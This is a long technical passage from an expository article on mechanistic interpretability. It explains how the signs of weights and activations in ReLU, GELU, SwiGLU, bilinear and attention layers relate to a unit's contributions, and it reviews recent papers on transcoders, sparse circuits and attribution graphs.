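With a direct linear connection from the inputs to the output, $h_2$ is unnecessary and the weight on $h_1$ is −1 instead of +2. The output is still 4 at (3, 1) and −6 at (1, 3).

Sometimes the linear terms cancel by themselves. The pre-activations $x_1 - x_2$, $x_2 - x_3$ and $x_3 - x_1$ add up to zero, so three ReLU units with these pre-activations and equal outgoing weights can all be flipped together without changing the network's output. At (3, 1, 2), the original units output 2, 0 and 0, and the flipped ones output 0, 1 and 1, so both sets sum to 2. Theiss and colleagues include such coupled groups in their catalogue of symmetries. But the cancellation has to be exact, so a trained network is unlikely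 to contain such a group by chance.

### Where a linear route is available

A network has a free linear route if it contains an adjustable linear map from the unit's inputs to its targets. Some tools for interpreting networks have one. A transcoder is a small auxiliary network that imitates one component of a model, such as a layer of hidden units, using features that are rarely active. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a linear skip:

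$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ is learned, so it could absorb the linear term of any flipped feature, and $b_2$ could absorb the constant. If the features used plain ReLU, each could therefore be replaced by its opposite without changing the transcoder's output. Paulo and colleagues used TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values, so the replacement is not exact in their version because flipping a feature could change which values are kept.

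Sparsity is also a reason to prefer one of the two. If a ReLU feature is active on 1% of inputs, its opposite is active on nearly all the others. Training that rewards rarely active features will select the first, but the function itself doesn't determine this preference, which is only about how to describe it.

A transcoder with the skip imitates the component it replaces more closely. In the language model Pythia 160M, replacing a component with a plain transcoder raised the model's loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for a transcoder with the skip, both with 32 active features. Paulo and colleagues suggest that with the skip, the features don't have to reproduce a linear map.

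An ordinary residual connection cannot supply the extra $wz$ needed to flip a unit with outgoing weights $w$. Like the connections that can, it adds a term to the layer's output, but it has no weights to change, so that term is always exactly the layer's input $x$.

Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, studied the closely related question of whether a layer can do without its residual connection. They asked when $x$ plus the output of a hidden layer equals the output of another hidden layer of the same width. Flipping units can sometimes achieve this. In the simplest case, each coordinate has one unit that subtracts its positive part:

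$$x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

They proved that for ReLU and GELU layers without biases, this works for typical weights only if there is a set $S$ of units for which

$$W_{\text{down}}[:,S]\;W_{\text{up}}[S,:] = -I,$$

where $W_{\text{up}}$ holds the incoming weights, $W_{\text{down}}$ the outgoing ones, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Flipping exactly those units adds $x$ to the output. With a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions, the condition amounts to a million equations that must all hold exactly, so almost no choice of weights satisfies it. For the same reason, Mijoski and Karbevski don't count sign flips as a symmetry of these layers.

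A layer with spare units can implement its own linear path. A pair of units with opposite incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights computes $w f(z) - w f(-z) = wz$, which is linear in $z$. Mijoski and Karbevski show that one extra unit per dimension of $x$ is enough to absorb the residual connection, and that fewer are almost never enough. Gated units, which multiply the activation by a second factor, have a separate sign symmetry.

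### Grammar on the negative side

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found that language models depend on the small negative outputs of GELU and SiLU (*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, ICLR 2026).

The main experiments used the 1% of units in each layer whose pre-activations were furthest from a normal distribution. Each unit's pre-activations were collected over a body of text and rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The distance used was the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The selected units tend to give very different outputs for similar inputs.

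Kong and colleagues set the negative pre-activations of these units to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity doubled when they did this to 2% of the units in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and to 5% in Qwen3 8B. Doing the same to randomly chosen units had much less effect.

They also tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The pairs came from BLiMP, which covers many kinds of grammatical rule, and TSE, which concentrates on agreement and similar dependencies between words. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. As a control, they zeroed the negative pre-activations of the units closest to a normal distribution, adding units until perplexity had risen by about as much as with the chosen 1%.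 This took 40% of the units in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Chosen 1% zeroed | Control with matched perplexity | Random 1% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TSE | 84.4% | 55.2% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3% | 77.9% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Mistral 7B | TSE | 84.6% | 54.6% | 87.2% | 84.5% |
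| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5% | 80.6% | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | TSE | 84.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 84.7% |

In Llama and Mistral, zeroing the chosen units lowered TSE scores nearly to chance, while the control did not lower them. On other abilities, the control mostly did more harm. Llama's score on easy science questions fell from 81.1% to 76.2% with the chosen units zeroed, and to 60.4% with the control. The contrast was weak in Qwen. Its grammar scores fell less, and on several of the other tests, zeroing the chosen units had a larger effect than the control.

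One unit in Pythia 1.4B, a model with ungated GELU units, shows how negative values can separate words. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of similar inputs, such as the words "for" and "the", that produced very different pre-activations in this unit. In eight of the ten most separated pairs, both pre-activations were negative. ReLU would output zero for both, but GELU outputs almost zero for the very negative one and a noticeable negative number for the other. A positive outgoing weight therefore lowers its target mainly on the input with the less negative pre-activation.

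A further test made the negative outputs positive without changing their size. Doing this to 2% of the units raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Flipping the sign should do more damage than setting the outputs to 0, because turning −0.2 into +0.2 changes a contribution twice as much. But the increase is so large that the sign of these outputs must matter a good deal to later layers.

The random control is reassuring for reading weights because the negative outputs of a typical 1% of units hardly matter. But a small minority of units can't be treated as if they used ReLU, and these units can't be identified from their weights alone. Llama, Mistral and Qwen also use gated units, so a negative SiLU output alone doesn't determine the direction of a unit's contribution. The case for reversed contributions is clearest in Pythia, where zeroing the negative pre-activations of 5% of units also harmed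 grammar, and the harm grew during training as the units' distributions became less normal.

### A model trained to have readable weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the weights largest in magnitude in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested individual weights in models of this kind.

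Gao and colleagues use GELU in the hidden units. At many points in the model, they also apply AbsTopK, which keeps the values furthest from zero, usually a quarter of them, and sets the rest to zero. It would therefore keep −3 before +2. They normalise activations without subtracting the average, so that zero keeps a special meaning. Zero also has a special meaning in Nauta and colleagues' PIP-Net, where it is the lowest possible score, but in this model active values can be on either side of it.

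Their clearest example is a circuit that closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and their diagram marks every weight as positive or negative. It works in two steps:

1. An early layer produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
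2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second. A positive value leads the model to predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

The paper calls the second signal a neuron in the text, but its diagram shows the signal as a coordinate of the residual stream. A GELU unit's output can't go below −0.17, whereas a coordinate of the stream can take negative values as large as its positive ones.

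Suppose this signal is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and that its weight to the score for closing with a double mark is +2. It then contributes +2 to that score after a double mark and −2 after a single one. The connection is indeterminate when judged by its contribution, but it is easy to understand once we know the weight's sign and what each sign of the signal stands for. A ReLU network would need two units to carry the same information, one for each kind of mark.

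The choice of "positive for double" is also arbitrary. We could flip the sign of every weight that writes to this coordinate and every weight that reads from it, and the model's outputs would stay the same, because AbsTopK and the normalisation treat positive and negative values alike. Flipping one coordinate also leaves the zero weights at zero, whereas rotating the whole stream would make many of them nonzero. So in these models the coordinates of the stream have the same sign symmetry as tanh units, but the GELU units do not.

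Another signal is strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with maps to translate between their activations. On a line ending in "return True", they moved this signal towards its value for "while True" and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then gave a colon a higher probability. Someone who looked only for large positive activations would miss this concept, because the signal represents it with negative values.

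### Removing a signal that has two meanings

To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues remove as many nodes as they can while the model still performs the task well. They remove a node by mean ablation, which replaces its activation with its average over the training data. Circuits found this way were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance on the task, so OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the quotation-mark circuit as both sufficient and necessary.

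The effect of removing a signal with two meanings depends on the input. If the quotation-mark signal averages 0, freezing it at 0 lowers the score for a double mark by 2 when the string opened with a double mark, and raises it by 2 when the string opened with a single mark. Averaging these effects over both kinds of string would give zero and make the signal look useless. Gao and colleagues avoid this cancellation by measuring the loss on the task, which rises in both cases.

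Mean ablation also keeps a removed node's average contribution. If a node always outputs 3 through a weight of −1, it lowers its target by 3 on every input, but replacing its output with its mean changes nothing, so the node is left out of the circuit. A missing connection in such a diagram therefore means that variation in the signal it carries doesn't matter for the task, though the connection may still contribute a constant amount.

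Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test would replace a removed node with any value it takes on real data, and that this test was much harder for their circuits to pass. They still prefer mean ablation to swapping activations between paired examples, because swapping can miss parts of a circuit. For instance, when both examples in a pair use the same variable name, swapping has no effect on the part that copies the name.

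Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, adapted its pages to this model. It shows the inputs with the most positive activations next to those with the most negative ones and generates a separate description for each group. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, explain that both signs are meaningful here. In their example, a node activates most positively on the keyword "for" and most negatively on the function name "sorted". A positive weight from this node raises its target on "for" and lowers it on "sorted", so a page showing only positive activations would omit the effect on "sorted". They caution that the tool has not yet been fully validated.

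## Gated units, bilinear layers and attention

A hidden unit in most current language models multiplies two numbers, each of which can be positive or negative. The most common version is called SwiGLU, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes as standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2. A SwiGLU unit has two sets of incoming weights, the gate weights and the input weights, and both read the residual stream $x$:

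$$g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{in}}\cdot x, \qquad a = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u.$$

The unit then adds its activation $a$, multiplied by a vector of output weights $w_{\text{out}}$, to the stream. For a single target, that vector comes down to one output weight. With an output weight of +1.5, the four combinations of signs give these results:

| Gate $g$ | Input $u$ | Swish($g$) | Activation | Contribution |
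|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | +2.64 |
| 2 | −1 | 1.76 | −1.76 | −2.64 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | +0.81 |

The connection is indeterminate when measured by its contribution. Reversed contributions are small in an ungated GELU or Swish unit, but here they can be as large as ordinary ones because the input has no lower limit. A negative gate passes less of the input because Swish never falls below −0.28. With a ReLU gate, the contributions in the last two rows would be zero, but those in the first two would still have opposite signs.

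As with a tanh unit, the sign of the output weight is a convention. If we flip the signs of both the input and output weights, the two minus signs cancel. In the second row, the input becomes +1, the activation +1.76 and the output weight −1.5, and the contribution is still −2.64. We can't flip the gate's sign this way, because Swish(−2) is −0.24, not −1.76.

The flip does not change the product of an input weight and an output weight, and the sign of that product is the sign of the path. As long as the gate is positive, Swish($g$) only scales a linear path from the stream to the target, so a positive path through the input side stays positive. A path through the gate has no fixed sign, because raising the gate from 2 to 3 moves the contribution from +2.64 to +4.29 in the first row and from −2.64 to −4.29 in the second.

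### Comparing what a unit reads with what it writes

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classify units on this basis. They measure the cosine similarity between each unit's weight vectors, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. A unit writes more of what it reads if its input and output vectors have a cosine near 1, and removes what it reads if the cosine is near −1. Rotating the whole residual stream changes every individual weight but not these cosines.

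The flip reverses the sign of the cosine between the gate and output vectors, so only the cosine's size is meaningful. That leaves three cases for the input vector and two for the gate vector. Gerstner and Schütze treat a cosine as clearly nonzero if its size is above 0.5.

| Class | Input and output | Gate and output | Effect when the gate is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | aligned | adds more of the direction it detects |
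| Conditional enrichment | same direction | unrelated | amplifies the input direction if the gate's direction is present |
| Depletion | opposite | aligned | removes the direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | reduces the input direction if the gate's direction is present |
| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned | adds or removes the gate's direction, depending on the input |
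| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | writes a direction it doesn't read |

Suppose a unit's gate detects that a verb should come next, and its input and output vectors both represent the word "review". When a verb is likely, the unit makes "review" more likely if the stream already favours the word, and less likely if the stream already disfavours it. This is called a conditional enrichment unit because it amplifies the stream's existing preference, in either direction. When the gate is slightly negative, the unit does the reverse.

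Gerstner and Schütze classified every hidden unit in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all 12, the median cosine between input and output vectors was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of the units wrote to a direction they read, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half did. More than 80% of those were conditional enrichment units. Depletion units were fewer and were mostly in the last few layers.

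They suggest that early units add related facts, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that late units remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. They had not yet tested this by removing units. The pattern may also be specific to gated models, since earlier work on GPT-2, which has ungated GELU units, found most depletion units in the earlier layers. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so many of the classified units write something related but not identical to what they read.

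In most units, the gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular, but they often still detect related things. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). A unit with these two as its gate and input vectors has a large positive activation only when the incoming vector has a positive dot product with both. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and it picks out a concept more narrowly than a single vector could.

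### One unit in four situations

Tools for inspecting units usually list the texts that activate a unit most strongly. For a gated unit, such a list mixes two of the four sign combinations and may leave out the others. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) therefore separate the combinations in *GLUScope*. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens of its training data and, for each unit, counted how often each combination occurred and saved its 16 strongest examples.

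The main example is unit 9634 in the last layer. Its output vector points towards the word "again", but its gate and input vectors both point away from that word, so this is a depletion unit.

| Gate | Input | Effect on "again" | Typical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | raises it | no clear pattern |
| + | − | lowers it | the next word is an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" (67.7% of cases) |
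| − | + | lowers it | no clear pattern |
| − | − | raises it | "again" is correct or plausible, as after "once" (17.3% of cases) |

In two thirds of cases, $g$ and $u$ have opposite signs, even though the gate and input vectors are similar. The last row is the easiest to interpret. In it, a depletion unit reinforces a word that the stream already favours, which is the opposite of what its class suggests. This reinforcement depends on the negative range of Swish, so the activations are small and would not have appeared in a list of the strongest activations overall.

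The 2025 paper describes the same unit with the signs of its input and output vectors flipped and the gate's sign unchanged, which leaves the unit's behavior the same. In that description, the output vector points away from "again", and the most common combination is a positive gate with a positive input.

Another late unit in OLMo-7B, from the 2025 paper, has a gate that detects the absence of "when". If words about time are likely, the input is negative and the unit promotes "when". If they are unlikely, the input is positive and the unit suppresses "when" further.

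Gerstner and Schütze also found that the more closely a unit's input and output vectors agree, the less often its gate is positive. Enrichment units therefore have negative gates, which reverse their label, more often than depletion units do. The reversed effect is weak, however, and almost zero when the gate is very negative.

### Tracing circuits through signed units

Two papers from 2026 trace how a model reaches an answer through its individual gated units. Both treat a unit with a negative activation as distinct from the same unit with a positive one.

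Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, label each unit with the sign of its activation and attach a separate description to each sign. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, unit 11158 in layer 30 is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they picked out 23 units with clear descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Thirteen of the 23 had negative activations, so a search for positive activations alone would have missed them.

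One way to judge whether a unit helps an answer is to multiply its activation by the sensitivity of the output to that activation. Flipping the signs of the unit's input and output weights reverses the signs of both factors, so the product stays the same. For example, a unit with activation −2 and sensitivity −2 contributes +4, whichever of the two equivalent networks training produced.

Calculating the contribution of a link between units takes one more step. Suppose an earlier unit accounts for −1.5 of that activation of −2. The link helps the answer despite its negative sign, because it pushes the later unit's activation further below zero, the direction that helps. Arora and colleagues divide −1.5 by −2 to get a share of 0.75, then multiply that by the later unit's contribution of +4, which gives the link a contribution of +3.

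A gated unit multiplies its gate by its input, so scoring each factor by its value times its sensitivity counts the product twice. Swish($g$) is $g$ times a number between 0 and 1, which the method holds fixed at its current value. In the second row of the first table, that number is 0.88, so the activation is 0.88 × 2 × (−1) = −1.76. The gate and the input would each score −1.76, so the method halves both scores to −0.88. The gate's score is negative even though the gate is positive, because the score is its share of a negative product. Setting either factor to zero would remove the whole −1.76, so the half shares don't measure the effect of removing a factor.

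The method finds small circuits. About 200 units were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form after a singular or plural subject. The method also finds individual units that affect the model's answer. Arora and colleagues multiplied the negative activation of one unit in the "say a capital" group by factors from 0 to 2. In most of 50 such questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. Scaling is a good way to intervene on signed units because a factor of 2 strengthens both positive and negative activations.

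Inspecting hundreds of units by hand is slow, so *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates grouping and describing them. A group is of little use if half its units raise an answer and half lower it, because their effects would cancel when someone changes the whole group. *ADAG* therefore treats two units as similar only if they depend on similar input tokens and push the possible answers in similar directions. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of units within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs for a standard clustering method.

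For the Dallas question, the pipeline found a group it labelled as opposing southern capitals. Removing the group raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%, so it seems to oppose that answer. But for the same kind of question about Georgia, removing the group left "Atlanta" at 26.6%, while removals that had little effect left it at about 34%. The group therefore supported Atlanta, which is also a southern capital, so its effect on southern capitals has no consistent direction despite the label.

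A second test used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Without intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. Arora and colleagues removed or doubled whole groups of units and generated 50 answers each time. They also checked whether a group's contribution to the model's most likely first words correlated with harmful advice across about 150 versions of the prompt.

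| Group, as labelled by the pipeline | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful answers, group removed | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as their correlations suggest. The third has a reassuring name and a negative correlation, but removing it eliminated the harmful answers. Both changes to the fourth group increased harmful answers, so no single sign describes its effect. The mismatch is partly due to the choice of target, because a group's contribution to the first word of an answer can differ in sign from its effect on the advice that follows.

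### Bilinear layers

If we drop Swish from a gated unit, its activation is the product of two weighted sums, $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$. A layer of such units is called bilinear. In this form, signs are even less informative, because we can flip any two of a unit's three weight vectors without changing its output. But without the activation function, we can also rewrite the layer so that a sign rule holds again.

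The simplest case is a unit that multiplies two inputs. Its output equals a difference of two squares:

$$x_1x_2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{4} - \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{4}.$$

| $(x_1, x_2)$ | First square, divided by 4 | Second square, divided by 4 | $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| (−3, −1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| (3, −1) | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Because neither square can be negative, the first can only raise the output and the second can only lower it, like two ReLU units, one with a positive outgoing weight and one with a negative one.

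Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, do this for whole layers. For a chosen output, they collect the weights into a matrix $Q$, whose entries give the effect of each pair of inputs, so that the output is $x^{T}Qx$. Since $x_1x_2$ and $x_2x_1$ are the same number, they can average each entry with its mirror image and make $Q$ symmetric. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions $e_i$, its eigenvectors, which it only stretches or reverses. The factors $\lambda_i$ by which it does so are its eigenvalues. In these terms,

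$$x^{T}Qx = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2.$$

Each squared projection is nonnegative, like a ReLU activation, and its eigenvalue serves as its outgoing weight. For $x_1x_2$, the eigenvalues are +½ and −½.

The rule applies to the squares but not to the inputs, because raising $x_1$ can increase or decrease $(x_1+x_2)^2$, depending on the sign of the sum. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so a component responds equally to a pattern and to its negation. Each output also has its own set of eigenvectors, whereas all outputs share the same ReLU units.

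Pearce and colleagues first tried this on image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For the digit 5, the leading components with positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top and the curve at the bottom. Those with negative eigenvalues detect signs of other digits, such as an upward curve at the top right. For 4, the strongest negative component responds to the stroke that would turn it into a 9. Keeping only a handful of the several hundred components per digit changed accuracy by no more than 0.01%.

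One badly drawn 5 activated the positive components for 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the model chose 5 because the negative components for 5 responded least. With softmax, the signs of these eigenvalues are as arbitrary as those of ordinary class weights, because adding $|x|^2$ to every class score would leave the probabilities unchanged but raise every eigenvalue by 1, which could turn negative ones positive. Pearce and colleagues avoided this by using the difference between the two classes' matrices in a yes/no task, where the right answer was "true" for images similar to a certain handwritten 1 or to its negative. One large positive eigenvalue stood out, and its eigenvector matched the handwritten 1.

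In a small language model trained on children's stories, they found a circuit for negation. One output feature activates when a word like "not" coincides with a feature that favours negative words, and it favours positive words instead. Two eigenvalues of its matrix stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, much like the pair for $x_1x_2$. A sentiment feature alone excites both components equally, and they cancel, as in the last row of the table above. When a negation is also present, the positive component outweighs the negative one. On inputs where the output feature was active, these two components alone gave a correlation of 0.76 with its activation. They chose this example for its clarity, but two components also gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features in larger models.

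Dropping Swish worsens performance only slightly. At equal training time, a bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.336 for SwiGLU, though it needed about 6% more data to match SwiGLU's loss. The main obstacle is that existing models are not bilinear, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that bilinear layers have to be trained from scratch. It may be possible to convert an existing model instead. Pearce and colleagues gradually made the gates of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, linear during 400 million tokens of further training. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than with ordinary further training, and the gap was still shrinking.

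The squares also show that bilinear layers with different raw weights can compute the same function. A single unit with output weight +1 computes $x_1x_2$, and so do two units together with output weights +¼ and −¼. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, show that two bilinear layers compute the same function exactly when their symmetrised weights match, and use those weights to compare networks. In one test, they trained a digit classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. Comparing outputs on ordinary images did not detect the change, but comparing symmetrised weights detected it and traced it to class 9.

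The rule covers less in a network with several layers. The squares in the last layer are still nonnegative, but they are squares of quantities that earlier layers computed. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stacked three bilinear layers to classify photographs of house numbers, and reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network. They could still trace the components back to the image because the first two layers were almost linear. For a 3 that resembled a 9, the strongest component raised the score for 9, but many small negative ones lowered it, and 3 scored slightly higher.

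*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses signed squares to describe the activations of an existing model, Qwen 3.5. Adding the squares for two directions gives a detector that responds to either one, and most when both are strong. Subtracting the second square from the first gives a detector for "the first and not the second". A feature built from such a difference can be negative. One in the paper is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on "for" in other contexts.

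A single square has the same value for a direction and its opposite. Dooms and colleagues consider this an advantage when both ends of a direction stand for one concept, since an ordinary sparse autoencoder would need two features for it. But networks in superposition may store two unrelated features in opposite directions, as in the toy network with $h = x_1 - x_2$, and $h^2$ would merge them.

### Attention

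An attention head copies information from other positions in a text. At the current position $t$, it computes a query vector $q_t$, and at every position $s$ that it can see, a key vector $k_s$ and a value vector. The score of a position is the dot product of query and key, divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ts}$, and the head adds up the values in proportion to these weights:

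$$A_{ts} = \frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt d}}{\sum_r e^{\,q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt d}}, \qquad o_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,v_s,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and $v_s$ stands for the effect of position $s$'s value on a chosen target.

Attention weights are never negative, so they can shrink the values they copy but can't reverse their sign. Gao and colleagues' circuit for quotation marks depends on this, because its signal can be positive or negative and has to keep its sign on the way to the end of the string. The value and output matrices can reverse a sign, but they do so in the same way at every position.

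The scores, by contrast, are dot products, which sum products of signed numbers. With $q$ = (2, −1) and $k$ = (1, −3), the score before scaling is 2 + 3 = 5, and the 3 comes from multiplying two negative entries. Flipping the sign of the same entry in every query and every key leaves the scores unchanged, as with a gated unit's input and output weights. The difference of squares doesn't help much here either, because the query and key usually come from different positions, and the part of the matrix that cancels when both inputs are $x$ can then affect the score.

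A higher score doesn't have a fixed effect on the target even when every value is positive. The attention weights add up to 1, so whatever one position gains, the others lose. Differentiating the output with respect to one score, $z_{ts}$, gives

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial z_{ts}} = A_{ts}\,(v_s - o_t).$$

More attention to a position raises the output only if that position's value is above the current weighted average. The formula has the same form as the one for class probabilities.

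Suppose a head sees two positions with values 3 and 1 and equal scores.

| Change | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| Raise the second score by 1 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 1.54 |
| Set the second value to zero | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hide the second position from the head | 1 and 0 | 3 |

The two removals in the last two rows give opposite signs for the second position's effect. Setting its value to zero lowers the output, so by this measure the position was supporting the output. Hiding the position shifts its attention to the first position and raises the output, so by this measure it was opposing the output. The signs differ because zeroing the value measures what the head copied from the second position, while hiding the position also counts what the head would have copied instead.

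Both papers by Arora and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by holding the attention weights fixed, as attribution graphs also do. The papers treat each weight as a constant that multiplies a value, so their scores describe what a head copied and leave out any unit that mattered by changing where the head attended.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues study transformers that replace softmax with the product of two dot-product scores. The attention weights need not sum to 1, so raising one doesn't lower the others. If the two scores have opposite signs, the weight is negative and the head reverses the sign of what it copies.

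## Weights between sparse features in language models

A gated unit can have a negative activation, so the sign of its output weight doesn't determine the direction of its contribution. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing the same layer with different units whose activations are never negative.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, did this with transcoders, the layer-imitating networks to which Paulo and colleagues later added a linear skip. For a layer with input $x$, a transcoder computes

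$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The transcoder's units are its features, and it usually has far more of them than the residual stream has dimensions. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how active the feature is, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the feature adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. A training penalty on the activations keeps most features at zero on any given token.

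A transcoder's ReLU makes its feature activations nonnegative, even if the original units' activations are not. Suppose a gated unit has an output weight of +1.5 and outputs +1.76 on some inputs and −1.76 on others. A transcoder can approximate it with two features, one active on the first group of inputs with a decoder weight of +1.5, and one active on the second group with a decoder weight of −1.5. Each feature's contribution then has the same sign as its decoder weight.

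The virtual weight from one feature to a feature in a later layer is the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. With a decoder vector of (2, −1) and an encoder vector of (1, 3), the virtual weight is 2 − 3 = −1. If the earlier feature's activation is 4, it contributes −4 to the later feature's pre-activation. Rotating the residual stream can change all four vector entries, but the virtual weight stays at −1. Unlike the sign of a single coordinate, its sign therefore doesn't depend on the choice of basis. It does depend on the transcoder, since another transcoder for the same layer might learn different features.

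Tokens have virtual weights to features too. For one feature in GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found that the tokens with the largest weights were endings of European surnames, mostly Polish, such as "owsky" and "kowski". They could tell from these weights what the feature detects, without running the model on any text.

### Edges in an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to draw the steps by which a language model arrives at its next word. They call the drawing an attribution graph, and each one covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the likeliest next tokens, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

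$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight on that prompt. An edge is therefore a contribution measured from zero. Every feature in the graph is active, so $a_s$ is positive and the edge has the same sign as the weight.

The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation only if everything between the features is linear. Two parts of a transformer are nonlinear, so Ameisen and colleagues hold both fixed at their values on the prompt.

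Normalisation can make a source feature lower its target's input even when the virtual weight between them is positive. It divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size before a layer reads it. Suppose the stream is (3, 0), the source adds (1, 3), and the target reads the first coordinate, so the virtual weight is +1. If we divide by the vector's length, the target reads 3/3 = 1 without the source. With the source, the stream is (4, 3), its length is 5, and the target reads 4/5 = 0.8. The input falls because the source also makes the stream longer. If we hold the divisor at 5, the source contributes 1/5 = +0.2, which has the same sign as the weight.

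The second is attention. With the attention weights fixed, the virtual weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum of the direct route through the residual stream and all routes through attention heads. Only the direct part has the same sign on every prompt. Suppose the direct part is +2 and a head adds −5 times its attention weight. The total is +1 if the attention weight is 0.2 and −1 if it is 0.6. The edge always has the same sign as the total on its own prompt, but both signs can flip on a different prompt.

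Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why they have the values they do. For example, when a model completes "Aunt" with "Sally" because "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier, the graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why a head attended to it.

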